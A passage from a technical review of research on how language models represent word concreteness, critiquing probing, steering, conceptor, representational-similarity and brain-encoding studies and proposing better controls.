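With *p* = 0.39, R² is 0.88 and the correlation is 0.94. With *p* = 0.73, R² is 0.95 and the correlation is 0.97. The 0.97 is slightly too high, because a random split would sometimes put both copies of a noun on the same side. With an 80–20 split, the correlation would be about 0.96.

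Repetition could therefore account for much of the gap between 0.90 and 0.98, but not all of it. By the formula, to reach 0.98 overall, the probe needed a correlation on new nouns of about 0.97 if *p* was 0.39, or 0.92 if *p* was 0.73. So on new nouns it did at least about as well as fixed word vectors, and it may have come close to the limit.

All four models have the same correlation to two decimal places, and it barely changes from layer to layer. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, because they do not depend on how well a particular model or layer represents concreteness. A probe that had reached the highest correlation the ratings allow would also produce it.

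The lower correlation of about 0.80 for prompts with the noun in an earlier position is evidence against complete memorisation. If those prompts also contained no sentence, repeated nouns would still have given identical hidden states, and a probe that had completely memorised them would have predicted 39% of rows perfectly. An overall correlation of 0.80 would then mean only 0.64 on new nouns, hardly better than the 0.60 that Charbonnier and Wartena got from word endings and parts of speech. It seems more likely that the probe memorised the repeated nouns imperfectly.

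The drop to 0.80 also means that the 0.98 applies to a probe at one favourable position, immediately after the noun. Ghosh and Jiang's code is public, so anyone with the hardware could repeat the analysis with the rows split by noun.

### Literal and figurative uses from layer 2

Ghosh and Jiang next applied their probes to 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a rusty chain on a gate and a chain of events. For each layer, they subtracted the noun's human rating from the probe's prediction and averaged the differences:

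δ = mean (predicted concreteness − human rating)

In all four models, the average predictions for literal and figurative sentences differed from about layer 2 through the final layer. Predictions were higher than the human ratings for literal uses and lower for figurative uses. Repeated nouns cannot explain the gap between literal and figurative uses, because each noun appears in both.

The result is striking because two layers allow little processing, but that is also a reason to doubt that the model has computed the noun's meaning in the sentence by then. At layer 2, the last token can already draw on the surrounding words, such as "policy" and "salaries" in the figurative sentence about a roof. Flor cites research showing that abstract words mostly occur near other abstract words. A probe trained on Wikipedia could therefore have learned to predict lower concreteness whenever the surrounding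 words are abstract, which would give the right answer for most figurative sentences without any information about the noun's role.

Researchers could test this with sentences whose surrounding words suggest the wrong sense of the noun, such as "The committee discussed salary policy under a leaking roof", where a literal roof appears among abstract words. The probe should score "roof" as concrete if the early layers track the noun's meaning, but give it a lower score if it is responding to the surrounding words. The first layer at which the probe scores such sentences correctly would be a better estimate of where the model represents the noun's intended meaning.

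The results for verbs were weaker. "Grasped" is literal with a ball and figurative with an opportunity, and the probe for Llama gave literal verbs higher scores at every layer. But the gap was small, especially from the middle layers onwards. Ghosh and Jiang suggest that figurative use changes the concreteness of verbs less than that of nouns.

### Why do the studies name different layers?

The studies measured different things, as this summary shows:

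| Study | Input and place of reading | Probe | Easiest layers for concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | The word's own tokens, alone or in context | Linear | Later than for frequency, but before the final layer |
| *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* | Prompts with words from chosen parts of the scale | Linear | Shallow layers suffice for extremes; accuracy peaks in the middle |
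| Ghosh and Jiang, noun alone | Last token of a question about concreteness | MLP | About equal throughout |
| Ghosh and Jiang, noun in sentence | Last token of a question about concreteness | MLP | Early, with a second rise near the end |

The difficulty of the task explains part of the disagreement. If early layers already separate very concrete words from very abstract ones almost perfectly, later layers have little room to improve, so the best layer appears to be an early one. When the task requires finer distinctions, later layers can still do better, and the peak can come later. Both patterns appear in the same models in the study of Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

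The choice of which token's hidden state to read matters most near the end of the network. In later layers, a word's own hidden state increasingly encodes a prediction of the next token, which usually has little to do with the word's concreteness. At the last token of a question about concreteness, however, the next token is the rating. This could explain why the final layers give poor readings of concreteness in one study and good ones in another.

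The type of probe and how the data is split could also shift the peak. An MLP may stay accurate in layers where a linear probe starts to fail. If a noun appears in both the training and the test data, the best layer may be the one where the noun is easiest to identify, which is likely to be an early layer. Memorisation had a similar effect in Hewitt and Liang's test on ELMo.

A layer number doesn't fully specify where a probe reads from, because each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) specifies both the layer and the module when probing Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Studies that probe different points within the same layer may get different results.

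The two studies with linear probes are the better guide for reading the concreteness of words in ordinary text, because they do not depend on asking the model for a rating. For decoders, their results point to the middle layers.

### Concept Depth ranks tasks

Another well-known study, *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), uses "abstraction" differently, so it only seems to answer the same question. It proposes that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, and it describes its categories as levels of abstraction. Its "concepts" are nine datasets of yes/no tasks about facts, emotions and reasoning, such as judging whether a city is in a given country, whether a film review is positive, or whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips.

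They trained a linear probe at each layer of nine models to predict the correct answer. For the statements about cities, accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and came close to perfect. For StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and did not reliably stay above 70% at any depth. Larger models generally reached their best accuracy at an earlier relative depth than smaller ones.

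This ranks tasks by difficulty, not by how abstract their subject matter is. "A banana is a fruit" and "Justice is a virtue" are about equally easy to judge, although only the first is about something people can touch. Counterfact, one of the datasets that Jin and colleagues class as complex, includes, for example, the statement that Kanata South Ward is in Wisconsin. This is the same kind of claim as in the easy dataset about cities, but about a more obscure place.

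The ranking is also partly circular. Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers, so easy datasets naturally need fewer layers. They check the ranking against the accuracy of three models that answered the questions directly, but the two don't always match. CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine at 65%, yet it counts as easy because the probes' accuracy levelled off in shallow layers.

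Concept Depth therefore does not predict that a model needs more layers to represent *justice* than *banana*. A concreteness probe must place both words on the same scale, and the results for extreme words suggest it can do so within the first few layers.

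## Is concreteness a single direction, and can it steer what a model writes?

An MLP probe can predict concreteness ratings even if concreteness does not lie along a line in the hidden states. Evidence for a line first came from fixed word vectors. In *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, Wartena (2022) computed a concreteness direction by averaging the fastText vectors of 6,345 concrete English nouns and subtracting the average of all 18,307 nouns. The same calculation with 5,713 abstract nouns gave an abstractness direction. The two directions were almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.945 in English and −0.917 in German, where −1 means exactly opposite. Wartena concludes that concreteness and abstractness are two ends of one scale.

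The method partly guaranteed this result. About two thirds of the English nouns belonged to either the concrete or the abstract group. If all of them had, the overall average would lie on the line between the two groups' averages, and the two directions would be exactly opposite whatever the words meant. Only the nouns in the middle of the scale can move the overall average off that line. If the scale were perfectly straight, the average of these middle nouns would also lie on the line. Wartena's figures imply that it is off the line by about a quarter of the distance between the concrete and abstract averages in both languages.

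The direction also depends on the fitting method. In English, the direction from the abstract to the concrete nouns nearly matched the one from a regression that limits the influence of outliers (a cosine of 0.97), but not the one from ordinary regression (0.62). Ordinary regression still predicted the ratings slightly better (a correlation of 0.89 against 0.85), though this was not tested on separate words. Two quite different directions can therefore both predict concreteness ratings well.

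*Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) studied CharacterBERT, which builds its representation of a word from the word's letters. The paper found one axis that separates English words from random strings of letters. Concreteness varies along a second axis, at about 87 degrees to the first, which suggests that a word's concreteness has little to do with how word-like its spelling is. But the paper measured this angle in a low-dimensional map made with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together and can distort angles. The concreteness axis joins the average position of all the words to an average weighted towards concrete words. Such a line exists even if concreteness takes many dimensions to represent, so it doesn't show that concreteness is a single direction.

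### Combining the layers into one axis

Ghosh and Jiang looked for a concreteness direction in newer models, again using the last token of a question about a noun's concreteness. They selected 2,256 Wikipedia sentences with a noun rated 4 or higher and 2,116 with a noun rated 2 or lower, then calculated DiffMean at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They stacked the vectors as the rows of a matrix *W* and applied a singular value decomposition:

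W = U S Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are directions at right angles to one another, S measures how much of *W* each direction accounts for, and U records how much each layer contributes to it. The first direction is the *v* of length 1 that maximises

Σ (w⁽ˡ⁾ · v)²

where w⁽ˡ⁾ is DiffMean at layer *l* and the sum runs over all the layers. If DiffMean pointed the same way at every layer, *v* would point that way too. Otherwise *v* is a compromise, and Ghosh and Jiang use it as a global concreteness axis for the whole model.

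They tested the axis on their 500 pairs of sentences, each pair using the same noun once literally and once figuratively. A hidden state's position along the axis separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of around 0.90 from the middle layers to the last in all four models. They conclude that models compress concreteness into a single direction in later layers. The separation appeared earlier in GPT-OSS-20B, which they attribute to its mixture-of-experts design, where only some parts of the network process each token.

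The AUROC is good evidence that the axis generalises, because Ghosh and Jiang fitted the axis to differences between nouns, such as *banana* and *justice*, and it also separated two uses of the same noun.

The evidence that compression happens in the later layers is weaker, because longer vectors count for more in the sum. Suppose DiffMean is (0, 1) in an early layer and (10, 0) in a late one. The first direction is then (1, 0). The group averages in the early layer would not differ along it, even if (0, 1) separated the groups perfectly there. Hidden states usually grow longer towards the end of a network, and Ghosh and Jiang do not describe scaling the vectors to equal length. The low AUROC in early layers may only mean that the global axis is the wrong direction for those layers. Testing each layer with its own DiffMean would show whether the early layers also have a direction that separates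 the groups well.

They found that each model has an axis that works about equally well, and they also describe the direction as consistent across models. But they fitted the axes separately and did not map one model's hidden states onto another's, so whether the axes correspond is unknown.

### Do more dimensions make the separation worse?

Ghosh and Jiang argue that concreteness is a single dimension. When they repeated the test with the first two, three and four directions from the decomposition, AUROC was lower from the middle layers onwards, and they infer that the extra directions mostly add noise.

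But they averaged the scores along the different directions, which can lower AUROC even when a second direction is useful. Suppose literal uses average 2 and figurative uses 0 on the first direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.92. On the second direction, suppose literal uses average −1 and figurative uses 0, again with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of the first. The second direction also separates the groups, but with the opposite sign. The results are:

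- with the first direction alone, AUROC is 0.92
- with the average of the two scores, it is 0.69
- with the best weighting of the two scores, it is 0.94

A singular value decomposition doesn't fix the signs of its directions, since flipping a direction's sign in both U and Vᵀ leaves *W* unchanged, so a plain average of the scores can easily include a useful one with the wrong sign. A small classifier trained on the two to four scores and tested on new nouns would show whether the extra directions help.

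A deeper problem is that each layer contributes only one vector to *W*, because DiffMean has already reduced the difference between concrete and abstract nouns at that layer to one dimension. The second and later directions therefore reflect how the DiffMean vector rotates from layer to layer, not other ways in which nouns differ within a layer.

A line can be drawn between the average representations of any two groups of words whose averages differ, so finding one does not show that concreteness is a single direction. Testing that requires more than two groups. Researchers could sort nouns into narrow bands of concreteness and check whether the bands' averages lie in order along a straight line, as Bassi and Tomar did for bracket depth. Even then, a single direction would be only a rough summary if one fitted to words for thinking did not also work for words for emotions.

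### Recognising figurative language with the axis

Ghosh and Jiang next used the axis to detect figurative nouns in six existing datasets. The datasets cover idioms, metaphors and metonymy (referring to something by the name of a related thing, as when "the city" stands for the people who live there). They scored each noun by the position of its hidden state along the axis, at layer 20 in Llama. For comparison, they trained a classifier for each dataset on the full hidden state from the last layer. The table shows the AUROC for Llama. The last column gives the axis's performance above guessing (0.5) as a share of the classifier's.

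| Dataset | Axis | Trained classifier | Share of AUROC | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUA (metaphor) | 0.957 | 0.976 | 98% | 96% |
| MUNCH (metaphor) | 0.932 | 0.951 | 98% | 96% |
| MAGPIE (idiom) | 0.952 | 0.985 | 97% | 93% |
| EPIE (idiom) | 0.953 | 0.992 | 96% | 92% |
| ConMeC (metonymy) | 0.602 | 0.626 | 96% | 81% |
| MetFuse (metonymy) | 0.857 | 0.963 | 89% | 77% |

The axis does very well for a single number that needed no training on figurative language. Ghosh and Jiang state that it recovers more than 95% of the classifier's performance on every dataset, but it recovers only 89% on MetFuse. The share of the classifier's improvement over guessing is more informative, because random guessing would already reach 80% of the classifier's AUROC on ConMeC. The classifier may also be a weak standard, since it used the last layer, which is rarely the best one for reading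 a word's meaning in this kind of model.

Some of the success may come from the choice of nouns. For the metaphor datasets, Ghosh and Jiang sampled 1,000 metaphorical nouns and 1,000 literal ones without pairing uses of the same noun. If the literal sample contained more words like "table" and the metaphorical sample more words like "path", the nouns' ordinary concreteness would help separate the samples. Results were lower on the datasets with matched sentences, about 0.90 for the synthetic pairs and 0.86 for MetFuse, but these datasets also differ in the kinds of figurative language they contain. Scoring each noun by its Brysbaert rating alone would show how much of the 0.957 on VUA comes from the nouns and how much from their use in the sentence.

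### Steering rewrites towards either end

To test whether the axis affects what a model writes, Ghosh and Jiang asked each model to rewrite sentences "clearly and naturally". While the model wrote, they shifted its hidden states at one layer by 40 units along the axis. The shift was towards the abstract end for 100 literal sentences and towards the concrete end for 100 figurative ones. Two people then judged whether each rewrite was literal or figurative. The table shows how many rewrites out of 100 changed in the intended way.

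| Model | Literal to figurative, steered | Unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

Without steering, the models never made a literal sentence figurative, but they made about half of the figurative sentences literal. Steering added 9 to 15 successes in the first task and 15 to 36 in the second. Even the smallest effect in the first task, nine added successes in Gemma, is unlikely to be due to chance. If steering made no difference, the probability that all nine changes would go in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%.

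Steering therefore had an effect, but it is less clear that the effect depends on this particular axis. Ghosh and Jiang report no comparison with a random direction. They also steered each set of sentences in only one direction, and in both tasks they counted a change from one category to the other as a success. Steering that only made the model reword sentences more freely could therefore produce successes in both. Steering literal sentences towards the concrete end as well would help to rule this out, because that should not make them figurative if the effect depends on the axis.

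Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, did include random directions. Ghosh and Jiang are both co-authors of this study. It used a different direction, from literal image captions to figurative sentences. The researchers added it to the hidden states of a prompt that asked the model to continue a caption. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended idiom, metaphor, irony or sarcasm. For English, the average rates were:

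| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | Figurative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 13.8% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

Across six languages and four models, the random pushes generally had little effect, and the figurative direction had a larger effect in all 24 averages. This makes it less likely that random disturbance explains Ghosh and Jiang's results. But the control is still worth running, because in Qwen3-8B the random pushes produced almost a third of the total increase for English.

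Using a strength of 40 for all four models also makes them hard to compare. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts in three small models and found that the strengths that worked varied greatly with the concept, the prompt, the method and the model. With one method, Llama 3.2 3B needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other two models needed. GPT-OSS-20B may have changed most in Ghosh and Jiang's experiment because a strength of 40 suited it best. A higher strength wouldn't necessarily have helped the others, since Ghosh and Jiang report that higher strengths often added random noise to the text.

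### Concreteness or literalness?

Ghosh and Jiang built the axis from nouns that differ in concreteness but tested it on whether language was literal. In the steering experiment, they told the judges to consider the whole sentence rather than focus on any one noun. They acknowledge that concreteness and literalness differ and that the axis may also capture other, correlated properties.

The published rewrites suggest that steering changed how literal the sentences were more than how concrete the words were. One figurative sentence describes an apology as a bridge that helps to mend a relationship. When steered towards the concrete end of the axis, Llama wrote that the apology "provided a way to heal their relationship". This is more literal, but it drops the bridge, the only thing in the sentence that people could touch. Another rewrite removed a mirror in the same way. If the axis controlled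 how concrete a model's words are, steering towards the concrete end should add words for physical objects.

The rewrites in the other direction show a similar pattern. In one, a heavy door "battled" a woman's attempts to open it, and in another, a path "marched" hikers through a forest. The door and the path are still solid objects, but the verbs are figurative. These are a few selected examples. Comparing the average concreteness ratings of the nouns in all the steered and unsteered rewrites would easily show whether they are typical.

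The MetFuse results instead suggest that the axis tracks concreteness, not just literalness. The trained classifier's AUROC of 0.963 means that the model's hidden states contain enough information to recognise nearly all the metonymy, but the axis reached only 0.857. Ghosh and Jiang point out that metonymy usually changes a noun's concreteness less than metaphor does, because the noun still refers to something concrete. In "the city attacked the policy", for example, "the city" refers to people. A pure literalness axis should therefore recognise metonymy about as well as metaphor, while a concreteness axis should recognise it less well. ConMeC doesn't help distinguish these two explanations, because even the trained classifier did little better than guessing on it.

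Sentences in which only one of the two properties changes would separate the explanations:

| Pair of sentences | What changes | Concreteness axis | Literalness axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The root of the oak was rotten." / "The square root of 49 is 7." | Concreteness | Scores differ | Scores are similar |
| "The pigs ate the apples." / "Those pigs left their dirty plates in my sink." (about flatmates) | Literalness | Scores are similar | Scores differ |

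In the first pair, both uses of "root" are literal, but nobody can touch a square root. In the second, both uses of "pigs" refer to living creatures, but only one is literal. Ghosh and Jiang removed 14 sentences like the one about the square root from their synthetic dataset so that every abstract use was also figurative. The resulting dataset is cleaner, but it can't be used to distinguish abstractness from figurativeness.

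Steering can test the same distinction between concreteness and literalness. If a model is asked to write about a school, steering it along a concreteness direction should shift its text between desks and corridors at one end and education and discipline at the other, without changing the number of metaphors. Steering along a literalness direction should change the number of metaphors instead. Researchers would need to fit both directions, using literal and figurative sentences whose nouns are equally concrete in context to fit the literalness direction. If the two directions overlapped, researchers could remove from each its component along the other and steer with what remained. They should also include the usual random controls and have people rate concreteness and literalness separately.

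Liu and colleagues' direction can't serve as the literalness direction without changes. Image captions describe visible scenes, so a direction from captions to metaphors also runs from concrete to more abstract text. When the researchers replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, steering still worked on average, which suggests that the captions were not the only reason for the effect. Directions fitted to other kinds of figurative language also raised the rate of the intended kind. The researchers warn that their directions may reflect genre, register and wording.

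Their direction did transfer between languages. In 408 comparisons that applied a direction from one language to text in another, the average rate of the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. When they removed the component that each language's direction shared with the average of the other languages' directions, what remained steered less well in all 24 averages. Part of what makes text figurative therefore seems to have a similar direction in different languages, but nobody has yet shown this for Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness axis.

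### Context moves words in different ways

Adding a fixed vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. Wartena tried this with static word vectors to see whether adding concreteness could turn one sense of a word into another. The German word *Schule* can mean a school as an institution or as a building. Adding concreteness should bring it closer to *Schulgebäude*, "school building", but their cosine rose by only 0.02, from 0.64. The same step lowered the cosine between "replacement" and "successor", a word for its concrete sense, by 0.07. Across 20 ambiguous words, the gains were small or negative. A building and an institution differ in many ways besides concreteness.

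Hu and colleagues found that context shifted different words' hidden states in different directions, so its effect in language models isn't a fixed vector either. They describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure.

The shifts were nevertheless similar across models. To demonstrate this, the researchers predicted how a new word would move in one model from how similar words moved in it, using a second model only to decide which words were similar:

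predicted shift = Σ sⱼφⱼ / Σ |sⱼ|

Here φⱼ is the shift of a known word *j* in the first model, and sⱼ is the cosine between the shifts of word *j* and the new word in the second model. For example, if "hammer" and "saw" shift in similar directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the shift of "hammer" in Llama gets a large weight in the prediction for "saw". These predictions were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

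The similarity was also greater between more capable models. Across the models with published scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, similarity to Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.78 with the score. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. The more capable models may just have had better training data. A pattern can be very similar across models and still have many dimensions, so finding a similar concreteness axis in four models is not evidence that concreteness has only one dimension.

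Hu and colleagues' prompts did not contrast literal with figurative uses. Still, a figurative "roof" is a limit, a "ladder" is a career and a "window" is a period of time, so these nouns may well move in different directions when they become figurative. Ghosh and Jiang's pairs could test this. Researchers would subtract each noun's literal hidden state from its figurative one, then measure how much of the difference lies along the concreteness axis. An average of 80% would support a single direction. If the average was 10%, the axis would still help to detect figurative language, but steering along it would reproduce only a small part of the change that a figurative context makes.

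### Steering with many directions

If concreteness does take several dimensions, a conceptor might steer it better than a single vector. A conceptor is a filter that keeps some directions in a hidden state and weakens others. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, built conceptors from sentences expressing both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. The filter multiplies the hidden state's coordinate along each direction by

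gain = r / (r + λ)

where *r* is the average squared coordinate of the example sentences along that direction and λ is a constant. If λ is 1, a direction with an *r* of 9 keeps 90% of its coordinate, one with an *r* of 1 keeps half, and one with an *r* of 0.1 keeps only 9%. The resulting change depends on the hidden state, so the filter can move different words in different ways.

The success rate here is how often steering raised a text's score for the intended concept, with 0.50 meaning no effect. On 500 new prompts, conceptors had a success rate of 0.68 for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, while two methods that add a vector both had 0.56. The advantage was smaller for political leaning (0.53 against 0.50) and for expressions of depression (0.54 against 0.50 for the better vector method). Conceptors had the largest advantage in layers where the concept spread over many directions, and the methods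 performed about equally where a single direction captured most of the variation.

When the researchers blended the filtered hidden state with the original, conceptors also damaged the text less often than the two methods that add a vector. They produced repetitive or incoherent text in 13% of settings, compared with 30% and 58% for the other two. Replacing the hidden state entirely with the filtered one was more effective but raised the failure rate to 38%.

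These comparisons don't show that a conceptor would outperform Ghosh and Jiang's axis. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' DiffMean method subtracts the average of random sentences from the average of sentences from both ends of the concept. For sentiment, this pushes the text towards sentiment in general rather than from negative to positive. Their conceptors don't select an end either, so a conceptor built from concrete and abstract sentences might make concreteness more prominent in the text without making the text more concrete.

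The extra directions may not belong to the concept at all. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues split the variation that a conceptor learns from into two parts:

R = pR₊ + qR₋ + pq δδᵀ

R₊ and R₋ describe how sentences vary within each end of the concept, δ is the difference between the averages of the two ends, and *p* and *q* are the shares of sentences from each end. The last term is the line DiffMean finds. The first two terms contain all other variation among the sentences, which the researchers caution can include topic and wording.

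They then tested whether the directions carry over to new material by fitting conceptors on all but one group of texts, such as reviews from two of three domains. They measured how much of the difference between the two ends in the remaining group lay within the first 20 directions. In each model's final layer, the 20 directions captured between 14.5 and 56.2 percentage points more of this difference than the DiffMean line did. Some gain is expected, since 20 directions will almost always capture more than one does. In a separate test on sentiment and political leaning, directions fitted to sentences that expressed the concept did better than those fitted to neutral sentences on the same topics, so topic alone does not explain what they capture.

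Researchers could run this test on concreteness by leaving out one kind of word at a time. For example, they would fit DiffMean and a conceptor on tools, animals, emotions and words for thinking, then measure how much of the difference between foods and social roles each captures. As a control, they would also need 20 directions fitted to nouns of similar concreteness. If DiffMean captured nearly as much as the conceptor, a single direction would be enough for most purposes. If it captured much less, and the control directions did not close the gap, that would suggest that different kinds of words are concrete or abstract along different directions.

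## Do models organise concreteness as people and brains do?

Probes and steering start from concreteness ratings that people gave to one word at a time. Researchers can also compare how people and a model arrange a whole set of words, without first asking anyone about concreteness. If both place *banana* near *hammer* and far from *justice*, concreteness may be part of how both organise concepts. Researchers can make similar comparisons with brain activity.

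### Comparing distances between words

Human judgements and hidden states are different kinds of data, so nobody can compare them number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between words instead. Here are some made-up distances for three words:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| banana–hammer | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| banana–justice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| hammer–justice | 0.8 | 0.7 |

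*Banana* and *hammer* are the closest pair in both columns, but the furthest pair differs. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.5. It would be 1 if the pairs were in the same order in both, even though the model's distances cover a narrower range.

RSA also works for a single property, using the difference between two words' ratings as the distance between them. If *banana* has a concreteness rating of 5, *hammer* 4.9 and *justice* 1.5, the distance is 0.1 between *banana* and *hammer*, 3.5 between *banana* and *justice*, and 3.4 between *hammer* and *justice*. The correlation of these distances with the model's distances measures how closely the model's arrangement matches one based on concreteness alone.

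### Forty German nouns

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, used RSA on 40 German nouns. They showed 40 people three nouns at a time, such as the German words for "body", "face" and "figure", and asked which was least like the other two. Each person judged 247 of the 9,880 possible triplets, enough for the group to cover every triplet once.

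When someone picks the odd one out of three nouns, the other two count as similar. Each pair appears in 38 triplets, and its similarity is the fraction of those in which people left the pair together. The task did not mention concreteness, and participants rated the nouns for concreteness only afterwards. Even so, the distances between nouns from the task correlated at 0.53 with their differences in concreteness, after the researchers controlled for word frequency, length and spelling.

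They then compared people's distances with those from five models:

| Model | Alignment with people's judgements | Alignment with concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 (not significant) |

To measure how much of the alignment with people depended on concreteness, they fitted a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness and subtracted the prediction from the vector. Alignment fell in every model, by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, in word2vec, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or spelling similarity had a significant effect in only a few cases, and the effect was always below 7.6%.

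Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. The convergence on concreteness is well supported for these nouns, but the claim about other dimensions isn't, because almost four fifths of the alignment remained after concreteness was removed. Some of that remainder may still be concreteness, since the removal was linear and used automatically generated ratings, which correlated at 0.86 with the participants' own. But much of it probably comes from other aspects of meaning.

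The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness. The researchers took all 40 from the cluster of related nouns in which concreteness varied most. When three nouns are alike in other ways, concreteness has a good chance of deciding which is the odd one out. Concreteness might matter less in a set that mixed animals, tools and virtues. It is also hard to separate from imageability, since the two correlate at 0.93 across the 40 nouns. Removing imageability changed the alignment less than removing concreteness did, but the change was still significant in four of the five models.

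### Why GPT-2's result is hard to interpret

Iaia and colleagues used input embeddings for BERT and GPT-2, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. The table doesn't show that GPT-2 organises meaning less like people than word2vec does, because they did not test the deeper layers, where most of the processing happens. They mention that Bruera and colleagues (2023) did find a relationship with concreteness in an Italian version of GPT-2, using whole sentences and averaging over layers.

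GPT-2's input embeddings may contain some information about concreteness too, because removing it significantly lowered their alignment with people. RSA can miss a property that accounts for only a small part of the distances between words. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first for concreteness and the second for something unrelated:

- *banana* is at (1, 0) and *hammer* at (1, 10)
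- *justice* is at (0, 0) and *hope* at (0, 10)

A probe that uses only the first number separates the concrete words from the abstract ones perfectly. But the second number varies ten times as much, so it mostly determines the distances between words. *Banana* is 1 away from *justice* and 10 away from *hammer*. Across the six pairs, the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in concreteness is exactly 0.

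### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

An encoding model avoids this problem by learning which parts of a hidden state to use. An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, which are small cubes of tissue. People read or hear sentences in the scanner, and researchers run the same sentences through a language model. For each voxel *v*, they then fit

predicted response = w_v · h + b_v

where *h* is the hidden state for the sentence. This is the same calculation as a linear probe, with a brain response in place of a rating. Researchers fit the weights on some sentences and correlate the predicted and measured responses on others. They often divide the result by the highest correlation that noise in the scans would allow.

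Yao and colleagues also used encoding models to study the concreteness units they had switched off in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. So far they have published the results only as a conference abstract. With all units active, the noise-corrected correlation between predicted and measured brain responses was about 0.56 for both models on one set of scans, and 0.47 and 0.45 on another.

Switching off these units had made Gemma's own concreteness ratings much less like people's, with weaker evidence for Qwen. The effect on predicting brain activity was much smaller. In the angular gyrus, which many studies associate with concrete words, the score changed as follows:

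| Model | Concreteness units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.042 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.010 | +0.032 |

In both models, switching off the concreteness units hurt the predictions more than switching off random units. But in Qwen, most of that difference arises because switching off random units improved the predictions. If switching off random units can change the score by 0.032, a drop of 0.010 means little. The abstract gives no margins of error for these changes. The researchers also refitted the encoding model after switching units off, so it could pick up the same information from the remaining units. The small drops therefore don't show that concreteness is unimportant for predicting angular gyrus activity.

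### What do the model and the brain share?

An encoding model can succeed by using any information in the hidden states that is related to brain activity. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) examines how much of this information concerns meaning. It compares Llama 2 7B with 65 properties, such as how strongly a word in its context relates to colour, motion or fear. Four language models produced the property scores, which the researchers had checked against human judgements in earlier work. The brain data came from seven people who listened to stories.

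Kolling and Toneva fitted one encoding model to the hidden states, one to the properties and one to both. The share of variation that both sources explain is

shared = r²(hidden states) + r²(properties) − r²(both)

Across the whole brain, this came to 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028. The hidden states could predict almost everything that the 65 properties could, but even the hidden states explained less than 4% of the variation in brain responses.

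The researchers then compared the ten properties with the most concrete names, such as "face", "music" and "taste", with the ten most abstract, such as "cognition", "duration" and "benefit". The concrete properties overlapped more with the model's hidden states in the brain activity they explained, both across the whole brain and in three of four language-related regions. The amount that the properties explained alone did not differ reliably between the two groups. This suggests that the concrete properties predict brain activity better overall, and that the model contains nearly all of this information. That is a simpler reading than that the model handles concrete meaning in a more brain-like way. The test also compares kinds of property rather than kinds of word, since *justice* has a score for "face" just as *banana* has one for "benefit".

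### Splitting hidden states into readable features

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, looked for the features of a model that predict particular voxels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For Gemma 2 2B, it turned 2,304 numbers into about 32,000 features. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

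The scans came from eight people who each heard 200 varied sentences three times. An earlier analysis of the same scans, *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals* (2025), found two main patterns in how voxels respond to sentences. One varies with how hard a sentence is to process, and the other with how abstract or grounded in perception its meaning is.

Lepori and colleagues used these patterns to define groups of voxels. From each person's reliable left-hemisphere voxels, they labelled the 20 whose responses rose most with the abstractness of the sentences "Abstract" and the 20 whose responses fell most "Concrete". Voxels in either group had to correlate at less than 0.14 with the difficulty pattern, which is about the limit of what would be expected by chance with 200 sentences. This gave 160 voxels of each kind.

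For each voxel, a regression then selected a few features, 18 on average, that predicted its responses. It also always included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are to the model. Surprisal alone was enough for voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but the Abstract and Concrete voxels needed the features as well. The features that mattered most for the Abstract voxels were these:

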